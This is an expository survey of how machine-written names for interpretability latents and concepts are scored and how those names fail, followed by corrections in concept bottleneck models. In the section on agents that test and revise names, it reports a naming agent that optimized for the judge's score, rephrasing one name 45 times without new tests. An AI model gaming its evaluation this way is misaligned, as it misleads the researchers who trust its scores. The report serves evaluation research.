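A name can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word *stop*" has high recall because it covers every case in which the latent is active, but low precision because it also covers many in which the latent is inactive. The name "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision but misses the cases with "won't".

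Most scores give the name to a judge, usually a language model, and test how well the judge can use it.

| Score | Judge's task | Names that score well |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predict the activation on every token | say where the concept is active and how strongly |
| Detection | decide which whole passages activate the concept | identify the right kind of passage, even if they get the token wrong |
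| Fuzzing | decide whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones | identify the right tokens, even if they ignore the context |
| Intervention score | read text generated while the concept is changed, and rate how likely the name is | describe the concept's effect on the output |

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Bills and colleagues introduced it, and researchers usually calculate it on a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. EleutherAI points out that it favours recall, so a name that is too broad can still score highly. It also takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to predict a number for every token.

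Paulo and colleagues proposed the other three scores in the table, along with two that take less compute. One measures whether the name helps a language model predict the passages, and the other compares vectors for the name and the passages. They recommend using detection and fuzzing together. A name that mentions a common word but leaves out the context that word needs can score well on fuzzing but should score worse on detection.

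The intervention score covers concepts that are easier to recognise by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One latent in Gemma-2-9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fits the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6. To calculate the intervention score, the judge reads text that the model generated with and without the intervention. The score is the average increase in the log-probability that the judge assigns to the name when the intervention is applied.

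When a judge gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. They can also compute it without a judge if people have annotated held-out examples for the property in the name. Suppose a latent's activations are 5, 3 and 1 on three photographs with snow and 4, 0 and 0 on three without. The snowy photograph ranks higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ROC-AUC depends on how the examples are ranked, not on the threshold for calling the concept present.

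A low score can result from a flaw in the concept rather than in the name. Meissen and colleagues trained directions for known attributes of artificial faces, so they knew the correct names. Those names scored only 88.2% on a version of detection that combines precision and recall, because the directions didn't match the attributes perfectly. Names written by GPT-4.1 scored 85.2%.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing scores as AUCs and concludes that choices in the naming and scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores.

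### A good score for a rare concept

Suppose a judge uses a latent's name to predict which of 100 texts activate it, when 50 do and 50 don't. The judge accepts 45 of the texts that activate the latent and 10 of those that don't. It correctly classifies 45 + 40 = 85 of the 100 texts, and 45 of the 55 texts it accepts, or 82%, activate the latent.

Now suppose the concept occurs once in 1,000 texts. Among 100,000 texts, 100 activate the latent, and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 19,980 (20%) of the other 99,900. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but only 90 of the 20,070 texts it accepts, or about 0.45%, activate the latent.

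In general, if the concept occurs in a fraction π of texts, and the judge accepts a fraction *r* of the texts that activate it and a fraction *f* of the others,

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Many latents are rarer than this. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical latent below 0.01%.

Meissen and colleagues test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples to save money and make scores easier to compare, but this hides the problem. ROC-AUC also hides it, because it doesn't depend on π. For a judge that only answers yes or no, the ROC-AUC is (*r* + 1 − *f*)/2, which is 0.85 here however rare the concept is.

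One way to correct for rarity is to test on a random sample of ordinary text, but you need about 50,000 texts to get 50 that activate this latent. Accuracy is misleading on such a sample, because a judge that rejected every text would be 99.9% accurate. Correlation is more informative, because the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth is 0.70 on the balanced sample but only 0.06 on ordinary text. A simulation score is a correlation, so it accounts for rarity if the test passages are a random sample, but not if they include extra passages that strongly activate the latent, as they usually do.

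An easier correction is to keep the balanced test and put *r*, *f* and π into the formula. Measuring π doesn't require a judge, only counting how often the latent is active in a large body of text. Measuring *f* is harder. Even if the judge wrongly accepted none of the 50 negative texts, *f* could still be almost 6%, and precision could be as low as 1.5%. Being reasonably sure that at least half the accepted texts activate the latent would require the judge to reject about 3,300 negative texts without a mistake.

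Researchers can also choose negative texts that the judge is likely to misclassify. Few random texts contain "stop", so the overly broad name "the word *stop*" would easily pass an ordinary detection test. It would fail if the negatives were sentences that contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't". Such negatives are an efficient way to find bad names, but the precision measured with them doesn't apply to ordinary text.

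*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) takes the explanations that Bills and colleagues generated with GPT-4 and tests whether each neuron activates on all the inputs its explanation describes and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether scores change when annotations are added or removed, and also analyzes rare concepts.

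### Agents that test and revise names

A name that seems too broad can be tested on new examples. Bills and colleagues automated a simple version of this test by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. This improved the scores.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a more elaborate agent in a project that began in autumn 2025. It reads examples that activate a latent at different strengths, proposes a name, writes sentences that should or shouldn't activate the latent, runs them through the model, and revises the name. One latent seemed to respond to "video", but the agent's test sentences about music videos did not activate it, so the agent concluded that the latent was about recorded evidence.

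The researchers compared the agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for naming latents in one step, and with experts who could test their own prompts and steer the model. On 27 latents from Gemma-2-2B, Delphi averaged 83.8% across three scores, the agent 81.6% and the experts 67.6%.

The experts' names scored worst, but they probably weren't the worst names. Delphi named one latent "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. An expert noticed that the latent also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but the name that included those phrases scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that qualifications confuse the judge, even when they make a name more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated names and judged all the names, so its scores may also be biased towards its own wording.

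The agent learned to optimize its names for the judge's score. In one case it rephrased a name 45 times, gaining about two percentage points, without running any further tests on the latent. It also rarely used its steering tool. The researchers estimate that about 15% of the latents are better described by their effect on the output, but detection and fuzzing don't reward such descriptions. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, thousands of times Paulo and colleagues' estimate for naming in one step. An agent like this may still be worth using on a few important latents if someone also checks its names with measures it wasn't optimizing.

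### Tests with people

Some studies have people judge names directly, because a language model only stands in for the people who will use them. The simplest method is to ask for ratings. Oikarinen and colleagues showed people the ten images that most strongly activated a concept in their ImageNet model, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name matched the images. The average was 3.91, compared with 3.65 for neurons in the original classifier, which CLIP-Dissect had named. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each concept came from. They gave lower scores, but still rated their own model's concepts higher (3.66 versus 3.30). Because raters see only the strongest examples, a name could score well even if it is as broad as "animal" or fits none of the weaker examples.

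The odd-one-out test, which Ghorbani and colleagues used for ACE, doesn't involve names. Concepts score well when their examples visibly belong together, and the test's difficulty depends on the intruder. People will easily spot a car among pieces of zebra, but they need a much more precise idea of the concept if the intruder is another piece of a zebra. They can also find the intruder every time without agreeing on what the other images have in common.

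In the most demanding test, people predict what the model will do. Poché and colleagues divide this into two abilities, predicting a concept's activation from the input and predicting the model's output from the activations. The test measures how useful the explanation is as a whole, so it needs a comparison group that sees no explanation. It tests the names only if participants have to work out for themselves whether a concept is present. If they are shown that concept 7 is high, they can learn that the model then outputs "wolf" without knowing that concept 7 responds to snow.

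## How names can be wrong or biased

Besides being too broad or too narrow, a name can be false because the latent follows a different pattern or no pattern at all. A name can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a latent but not the latent's effect on the model's output. For example, snow in the input may activate a latent named "snow", but turning the latent up may not make the model more likely to write about snow.

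### Naming from the strongest examples

Most names come from the inputs that activate a concept most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small share of its effect on the output. The inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different.

Suppose a volcano in a photograph adds 10 to a neuron's activation and smoke adds 2. Among a million photographs, 100 contain a volcano and 10,000 contain smoke. The photographs that activate the neuron most strongly will all contain volcanoes, so a researcher who sees only those might name it "volcano". But volcanoes add only 1,000 to the total activation, while smoke adds 20,000. If the neuron's effect on the output is proportional to its activation, smoke is responsible for about 95% of that effect, so the name is much too narrow.

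To address this, Oikarinen and Weng describe the neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, here 10 × volcano + 2 × smoke. This gives a predicted activation for any photograph (12 for a smoking volcano), so researchers can check the description over the whole range of activation strengths. However, the description is longer and harder to understand.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports several names that are too narrow. The latents come from public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and the language model o4-mini wrote the names. A latent named for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to "exposure" in a passage about photography. Another, named "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". In ordinary text "coff" is presumably almost always the start of "coffee", so a model naming the latent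 would rarely see the exception.

The coffee latent's effect matched what activated it. When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". Someone who relied on the name and turned the latent down to suppress talk of coffee would also have changed the model's wording about funerals.

An even worse case was a latent named for discussions of climate change, which was active on 96.67% of all tokens. How often a latent is active is easy to count, and showing that number beside the name would have exposed the error. Test sentences that use the same word in another sense would have exposed the other two. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such names are.

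### A different dataset, a different name

A name can also depend on which texts the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking documents or cards out of briefcases and pockets. Each set would have supported a confident name for the neuron, unrelated to the names suggested by the other two.

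To see how general this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets containing the sentences farthest along a random direction. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

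Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within one region, the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, and their similarity makes them seem to share a concept. In another region, the sentences farthest along the same direction are a different group of neighbours.

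Some meanings do carry over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction, and found such trends for 27% of word-and-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in Wikipedia. If the two datasets were unrelated, about 3% of pairs would show the same trend in both by chance. The actual figure was 5.9%, which is above chance but only a small part of the apparent trends in either dataset.

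The remedy is to search several datasets and keep only the patterns that recur. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, did something similar for sparse autoencoders by varying the language. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between the two without changing a word. Karne selected latents in Gemma-3-27B that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose machine-written names described the content. The table shows how often these latents failed to respond to another version of the sentence.

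| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, standard translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One latent, named "political leaders", responded to every version of a sentence about a speech to developing countries except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The name is too broad because it implies that the latent responds in every language.

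Part of the gap between Serbian and the other languages arises because Karne chose latents that already responded to English and Russian. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so some of the misses may be latents that responded earlier. A more general latent may also sometimes have responded instead.

A better naming model probably wouldn't have helped, because names from two different language models gave nearly the same ratio between the alphabets. This suggests that the problem is in the latents. Karne proposes taking the examples used for naming from several languages, or flagging latents that respond inconsistently to translations, but hasn't tested either idea.

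### What activates a concept and what it does

All these names describe inputs. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know how a concept affects the output, which even an accurate description of the inputs may not tell them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that using GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens worked far better, so suitable neurons existed but the explanations didn't identify them.

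*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead names latents by how they affect the model's output. One method multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Another holds the latent at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a name from the list.

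To test whether a name described a latent's effect on the output, the researchers had the model continue prompts such as "I think" with that latent turned up, then did the same for each of two random latents. A judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the name. For one group of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with input-side names and 56.5% with names from the first output-side method, compared with 33% for guessing. Input-side names were usually better at predicting which texts activate a latent. Combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

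The researchers also compared the input-side and output-side names by hand for 100 latents, using names that had passed both tests. The names were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output-side name was a more general version of the input-side one, and for another 23% the two were complementary. For example, one latent responds to competition in business and promotes words about war, a connection also found in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the names had no clear relation.

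Output-side names can help activate latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents for which a public catalogue listed no activating text, and built prompts from the words each one promotes. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in one type of autoencoder and 9.1% in another. Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends partly on the dataset, as its name does. However, most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and a single token, so some of these latents may rarely matter in ordinary text.

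A name can also fit a latent's effects at one steering strength but not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Gemma-2-2B-it whose strongest examples suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "as an AI". They asked the model questions about its interests while adding varying amounts of the latent's direction. Without steering, 97.2% of replies contained a disclaimer and 5.6% were written mainly as "we". With a moderate negative amount, disclaimers fell to 61.1%, as expected from the name, but every reply was now written as "we", which the name doesn't explain. The replies were about as varied as before and 88.9% had no repeated phrases, so the steering hadn't simply broken the model.

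The result for a similarly named latent in Qwen3-1.7B is less clear. Turning it up should have produced more disclaimers, but the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to write about the nature of thought. Only 12 of the 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so much of this change may be due to the model's output breaking down. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, partly because strong steering had already garbled the text. The Gemma case shows that such switches happen, but nobody knows how often.

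Names of single latents can also fail to describe what several latents do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen latents with names unrelated to cooking (philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder). Turning down any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they turned down all three, 4 of 12 recipes had meaningless codes in place of ingredients or quantities. Such codes appeared in only 2 of 400 recipes when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions.

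Ronge and colleagues report smaller surprises of the same kind. When they turned up a latent for tennis, the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and became tennis only at a higher setting. The soccer answer was a single reply, so it may have been chance. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" is stronger evidence, because at three different settings it made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird.

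The best remedy is to write a name from both sides, then test it at several strengths and check that the text is still coherent. Testing one latent at one strength would have missed both the "we" voice and the ruined recipes.

### The namer's words and associations

A naming method can only use the words available to it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, name latents without a language model, using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent that is active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" gets that name. The tags are people's own words, but using them amounts to using annotations for the naming step, and a latent for something nobody tags can't get a correct name.

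Output-side names start from the model's tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly for concepts that no word expresses naturally, such as a position in the text. For image models, *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose names and an image generator to draw them, so it can miss a concept that the generator draws badly, such as "weighted axis".

A namer may also pick a word for something that usually accompanies the concept. If most photographs of steam trains show tracks and smoke, a neuron that responds to tracks could easily be named "steam train". *LINE* checks for this by using an image-editing model to remove only the named object from the scene. For neurons named "volcano" and "steam train", the activation dropped almost to zero, so the background alone was not enough to activate them. However, the editing model may have changed more than the named object,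 and a few examples are not enough to establish an error rate.

The same approach could measure social bias in names. Karne's results concern language, but one could also change only a person's gender or apparent ethnicity in a sentence or photograph. If a latent named "doctor" stopped responding when the doctor was a woman, the latent would be biased. To test the namer for bias, one could give it two sets of examples that differ only in gender or apparent ethnicity and compare the names. If it named one set "doctors" and the other "nurses", it would be adding its own association.

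### Common topics and rare ones

A list of names could mislead even if every name were correct. Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts are more likely than rare ones to get their own latents. Common concepts therefore take up more of the list, and someone who read it as an inventory of what the model represents would underestimate the rare ones.

Karne's results suggest that frequency also affects how reliably a latent responds. English accounts for 40 to 45% of web pages, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for under 0.3%, and people write Serbian online more often in the Latin alphabet than in Cyrillic. In the deeper layers, the miss rates follow this order. This evidence is not conclusive, because it covers only three related languages and includes no direct count of the model's training data.

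Frequency can also distort the matching of names to latents. Jørgensen and Hansen score each match by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of tagged posts that activate the latent, *FP* the number of untagged posts that do, and *FN* the number of tagged posts that don't. Suppose two latents each respond to 90% of the posts with their tag and 1% of the others. Among 10,000 posts, one tag appears 1,000 times and the other 10 times. The common tag scores 1,800/(1,800 + 90 + 100) ≈ 0.90. The rare one scores only 18/(18 + 100 + 1) ≈ 0.15, although its latent is just as good a detector.

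They correct for this by multiplying *FP* by a factor that puts every tag at the same assumed frequency. If that frequency is 1 in 1,000, the factor for the common tag is about 111, and its score also falls to 0.15. The two latents now tie, as they should. Scores based on few examples are still too noisy to trust, so the method discards any tag with fewer than 50 uses. The correction makes comparisons fair among the remaining names, but it doesn't help with the rarest topics, because finding those would require text chosen to contain them.

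### One model as writer and judge

The same language model often writes the names and scores them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B, each named by three language models. One of the three, Llama 3.1 70B, scored all the names, including its own. One of the researchers then checked 233 latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8, deciding which were well explained and what was wrong with the others.

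If the texts that activate a latent have no common pattern, a name that describes one is false. A rule based mainly on the scores accepted 58% of such latents as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. Three experts, each using software that extended their judgments to the whole set, correctly identified 67 to 87%. This shows that scores alone are a poor filter, but not how much of the problem comes from a model favouring its own wording.

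Using several namers from different companies helps if they make different mistakes. When their names agree, a user can be somewhat more confident in them. But Kim, Lee and colleagues warn that the models may share biases, and Karne's two namers did run into the same problem. The names can also sway people. One of the experts read the machine-written names before looking at the examples and later had to reverse three judgments. The two who looked at the examples first did not have this problem, so a reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the name.

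Adding reviewers also helped. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference judgments, the experts scored about 0.4 individually and 0.62 as a group. Nearly all of that gain came from replacing the software's guesses with human judgments, rather than from voting on disagreements.

### Concepts that disappear from the results

Researchers often drop the concepts they can't name. Suppose 300 of 1,000 latents have names that score 0.9 and the other 700 have names that score 0.5. The average is 0.62, but it rises to 0.9 if a study reports only the 300, although no name has improved. The remaining names may all be true, but the results give a false impression of the dictionary as a whole.

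Dropping unnamed latents can leave out a large share of the dictionary, perhaps about half in *DECODE*. In its sessions with three experts, 45 to 51% of latents ended up classified as well explained and 43 to 46% as having no coherent pattern. These are rough estimates, because each expert judged only about 100 latents directly and the software filled in the rest, often inaccurately.

Selection is reasonable when the aim is to find a few useful concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, because they want latents that can steer a model. They also tested their method on forums and a layer they hadn't used to tune it, which guards against choosing latents that scored well by luck. But readers can't learn much from their results about the thousands of latents they discarded. Ronge and colleagues similarly complain that researchers in prominent work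 on autoencoders tend to show the clearest examples without saying how many latents are less clear. Researchers can fix this by reporting how many concepts each filter removed and choosing their examples at random.

### The case for machine-written names

People could not check every name in a large dictionary. The experts in Kim, Lee and colleagues' study made 138 to 168 judgments in about two hours, or about one every 50 seconds. At that rate, checking a million names would take about 13,000 hours and, at the $70 an hour the experts earned, cost more than $900,000. Paulo and colleagues estimated that having a language model write a million names would cost $200.

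Machine-written names can also be good. GPT-4.1's names scored only three points below the correct ones in Meissen and colleagues' test on artificial faces. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) compared machine-written names with what people asked for. They had Qwen3.5-4B answer 20 prompts 30 times each and found the first two principal components of its activations. They steered the model both ways along each component, and a small Llama model named the difference between the resulting texts.

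Separately, eight people listed the style controls they would want for each prompt, such as formality. On average, 72.8% of the machine-written names matched one of these requests, compared with only 38.4% when the researchers analysed the text of the answers instead of the activations. People also rated how well the names fitted the steered texts, giving 4 or 5 out of 5 in 75.6% of ratings. The names are based on the model's outputs, so they describe what each direction does.

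The matching was lenient, since "snarkiness" or "cynicism" could count as "sarcasm" even though a cynical remark need not be sarcastic. The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of names matched, because the main directions mostly reflected the structure of the answers rather than their style. But people's requests agreed with one another only 47.2% of the time, so a machine-written name can differ from one person's wording without being wrong.

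## Correcting discovered concepts in bottleneck models

In a bottleneck model, someone can replace a predicted concept value with the true one and see whether the model's answer improves. This is a stricter test than turning a concept up or down. Koh and colleagues could run it easily because they had annotations for every concept, but the true value of a discovered concept is unknown at first.

### What a correction can show

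Suppose the model adds 2 points for a narrowed joint and 1 for a bone spur, and reports severe arthritis at 3 points. For the knee X-ray with a flaw that looks like a spur, it predicts both a narrowed joint and a spur, so it reports severe arthritis. When a radiologist changes the spur's value from 1 to 0, the total falls to 2 and the model no longer reports severe arthritis.

A single case like this proves little. But if corrections raise accuracy over thousands of images, the concept must roughly match its name, and the model must use it in roughly the right way. Ablation is a weaker test, because removing any concept that the model relies on will change its answers, whatever the concept is called. If a correction changes nothing, it is harder to tell why. The model may ignore the concept, may have already predicted its value correctly, or may get the same information from other concepts.

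Suppose an algorithm returns latent 212, which has a value of 0.4 on some photograph. We can't say whether 0.4 is right until someone decides what the latent stands for, usually by matching it to a concept with known annotations. Correcting the value then tests both the latent and the match, so a poor result could come from a problem with either.

### Vectors that hold more than a yes or no

The most favourable results come from Hill and colleagues. They start with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector, or embedding, instead of a single number. For each image, the model computes a vector *c*⁺ for the concept being present, a vector *c*⁻ for its being absent, and a probability *p* that it is present. It then mixes the two vectors:

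*ĉ* = *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻

A linear layer predicts the answer from the mixtures for all the concepts. To correct a concept, a person replaces its mixture with *c*⁺ or *c*⁻.

Each vector has 16 entries, so it can hold much more information than whether the concept is present. In one test, every image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the model has to give their sum. The annotations state only whether each digit is greater than 3. If all digits are equally common, someone who knew only those two facts could get the sum right at most 27% of the time. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 23%, but the concept embedding model scored 92%, so its vectors must contain more information about which digits are in the image.

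This is leakage, because the vector for "greater than 3" gives the final layer far more information than its name describes. Hill and colleagues use this extra information by searching the vectors for finer concepts.

### Splitting a concept

Their method, Concept Splitting, has four steps:

1. Run the trained model on the training images. For each concept, separate the vectors of images in which the model predicts the concept from those of images in which it doesn't.
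2. Train a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on each of the two sets.
3. Turn each latent into a new annotation. Images that activate the latent count as having the sub-concept, and all other images count as not having it.
4. Train a new model, called a hierarchical concept embedding model or HiCEM, on the original annotations and the new ones.

The first step looks for sub-concepts such as "apple" among images with fruit, so they can be present only if fruit is. The HiCEM builds this relationship in. It computes a vector and a probability for each sub-concept, and the vector *c*⁺ for "fruit" is the sum of the sub-concepts' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. To get the probability of fruit, the model averages the probability of the most likely kind of fruit and one minus the probability of the most likely sub-concept of "no fruit". If those two sub-concepts have probabilities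 of 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of fruit is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

A person can correct the HiCEM at either level. Marking "apple" as absent sets its probability to 0. Marking it as present sets its probability to 1, turns on "fruit", and sets the probabilities of the other kinds of fruit to 0. Setting the others to 0 makes sense for digits, since a digit can't be both a 4 and a 5, but less sense for a kitchen that contains both onions and carrots. There, correctly marking onions as present would erase a correct prediction about the carrots.

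### Matching sub-concepts to a concept bank

To find out what the sub-concepts meant, Hill and colleagues hid some annotations during discovery, in what they call a concept bank. For birds, for example, the first model learned only whether each body part was light or dark, and the bank contained the actual colours. They matched each concept in the bank to whichever of its parent's candidate sub-concepts had the highest ROC-AUC, if that score was above 0.7. They then trained the HiCEM and measured how well it predicted the matched concepts on new images.

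| Images | Label-free bottleneck model | HiCEM without Concept Splitting | HiCEM with Concept Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | – | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Birds | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Mammals | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Computer-generated kitchens | – | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The middle column is a control with the same architecture but no annotations for sub-concepts. Concept Splitting improved on it by 0.04 to 0.15. An ordinary concept embedding model trained on the same annotations had the same scores, so the improvement comes from the new annotations rather than the hierarchical design. The result also doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since a version that used clustering instead scored 0.90 on birds and 0.86 on kitchens.

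However, matching makes these scores higher than they would be in practice. Hill and colleagues excluded sub-concepts without a match from both the average and the HiCEM's training. The algorithm finds its candidates without the hidden annotations, but those annotations determine which candidates the final model learns. Someone with no concept bank would have to choose among thousands of latents by looking at example images.

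The threshold is also lenient. A latent that activates on half the images with onions and 10% of those without would score exactly 0.7. If a fifth of the images contained onions, only 56% of the images that activate this latent would show any.

The control isn't quite fair either, because it has only as many sub-concepts as the finished HiCEM, which leaves each concept in the bank a few candidates to match. Concept Splitting has up to 12,288 candidates from vectors with only 16 entries, so some latent is likely to lie close to almost any direction. Korznikov and colleagues' random autoencoders scored well on probing for a similar reason. A stronger control would draw 12,288 random directions from the same vectors and match them in the same way.

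### Asking people about the sub-concepts

ImageNet has no annotations for fine concepts, so Hill et al. asked 20 people instead, mostly students, colleagues, friends and relatives. The first model had learned 55 broad categories, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle". The researchers split these into sub-concepts and used CLIP to name each one from a list of 20,000 common English words.

Participants judged whether each name was an example of its parent category. They accepted 67.9%, compared with 4.0% of randomly chosen words. The 67.9% includes 7.3 percentage points from answers that the name and its parent meant the same thing. In those cases the method may have found nothing finer than the original category, so 60.6% is the better figure.

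People also judged whether images matched the sub-concept's name. They said yes for 54.8% of the images that Concept Splitting had assigned to the sub-concept, and for 0.9% of images drawn at random from all of ImageNet. The random images are a weak control, because very few of them would show, say, ships. Images of other vehicles would have been a better test of whether the sub-concept was specific to ships. People rejected 38.7% of the assigned images, and there is no way to tell from the study how many of those rejections were due to a bad sub-concept and how many to a bad name.

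### Corrections with mixed effects

On the five datasets with a concept bank, Hill and colleagues replaced the predicted values of matched sub-concepts with the true ones. Accuracy often rose, and on birds and kitchens it rose more in the HiCEM than in an ordinary concept embedding model with the same sub-concepts. Correcting the control without Concept Splitting could lower accuracy, which suggests that the new annotations gave the sub-concepts a meaning that the control's sub-concepts lacked. But some corrections to the HiCEM had no effect, and a few lowered accuracy very slightly.

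*Digging Deeper*, by the same researchers, extends the method to a further level of concepts. Its hierarchical autoencoder has 4,096 latents, each with its own set of 512 finer ones that can be active only when their parent is. A model called Deep-HiCEM then learns the resulting tree of concepts. To test it, the researchers changed the recipes in the kitchen images so that the variety of an ingredient mattered. For example, an apple crumble needs one variety of apple and a salad needs the others. The average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, again counting only matched concepts. Most of the varieties in the bank had a match in every run.

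Corrections again raised accuracy in many cases and lowered it in others, most noticeably on these kitchen images. The researchers suspect that the discovered annotations are inaccurate or biased. For example, the latent matched to "red apple" might respond only to red apples under bright light, so the model would learn to treat a high value as evidence of both the apple and the light. If a person then marked a red apple as present in a dim kitchen, the correction would be right about the apple but give the model false evidence of bright light. Erasing sibling concepts might explain some of the losses in the original HiCEM, but the deeper version combines its sub-concepts differently and still had losses.

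### A task with a known rule

Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule that sorts the robots in their task into two types, so they didn't need to match anything. Five features, such as a round head and antennae, add 6 points each, and pointed feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2. Robots with more than 16.5 points nearly always belong to one type, and those with fewer nearly always belong to the other.

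The models receive images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which they can't detect the knees, so a correction can supply information that the image doesn't. The researchers corrected a robot only if they estimated at least a 20% chance that doing so would change the answer. An ordinary neural network, which has no concepts to correct, was right 88% of the time.

| Concepts | Before correction | All concepts corrected |
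|---|---|---|
| The seven in the true list | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Six foot shapes instead of "pointed or flat" | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, annotated by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen with CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the true list, correcting the concepts raises the bottleneck model's accuracy from below the ordinary network's to above it. This is close to the best possible result, because the true list leaves out elbows and, under the rule, no model can exceed about 93% without information about them.

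The second row uses the list with only six of the ten foot shapes. Skirzyński and colleagues call its concepts "discovered", but no algorithm found them, so this row is evidence about incomplete lists, not about autoencoders or clustering. But discovery algorithms can also miss concepts that are rare in their data.

### When the needed concept is missing

With the incomplete list, the bottleneck model still scored about two points below the ordinary network after every correction. The gap comes from the robots with unfamiliar feet, for which even a perfectly informed expert can only mark all six foot concepts as absent.

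Under the rule, feet usually decide a robot's type when it has two or three of the five 6-point features, as 62.5% of robots do. Someone who knew every concept on the list except the feet could classify at most about 77% of robots correctly. The corrected model scored 77% on these robots, so it was already using the values it had as well as possible.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass on more than the listed concepts, including a concept embedding model. None beat the ordinary network on the incomplete list, even with perfect corrections. The concept embedding model had the missing information. A probe trained on its vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointed feet from flat ones 99% of the time. But a probe trained on familiar feet was right only 30 to 90% of the time on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. Like that probe, the final layer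 had learned only from familiar feet, so it made little use of the information.

### When the true value makes things worse

With CLIP's annotations, corrections lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute most of that loss to leakage. An incomplete concept list limits the benefit of corrections, but it doesn't explain why they would reduce accuracy.

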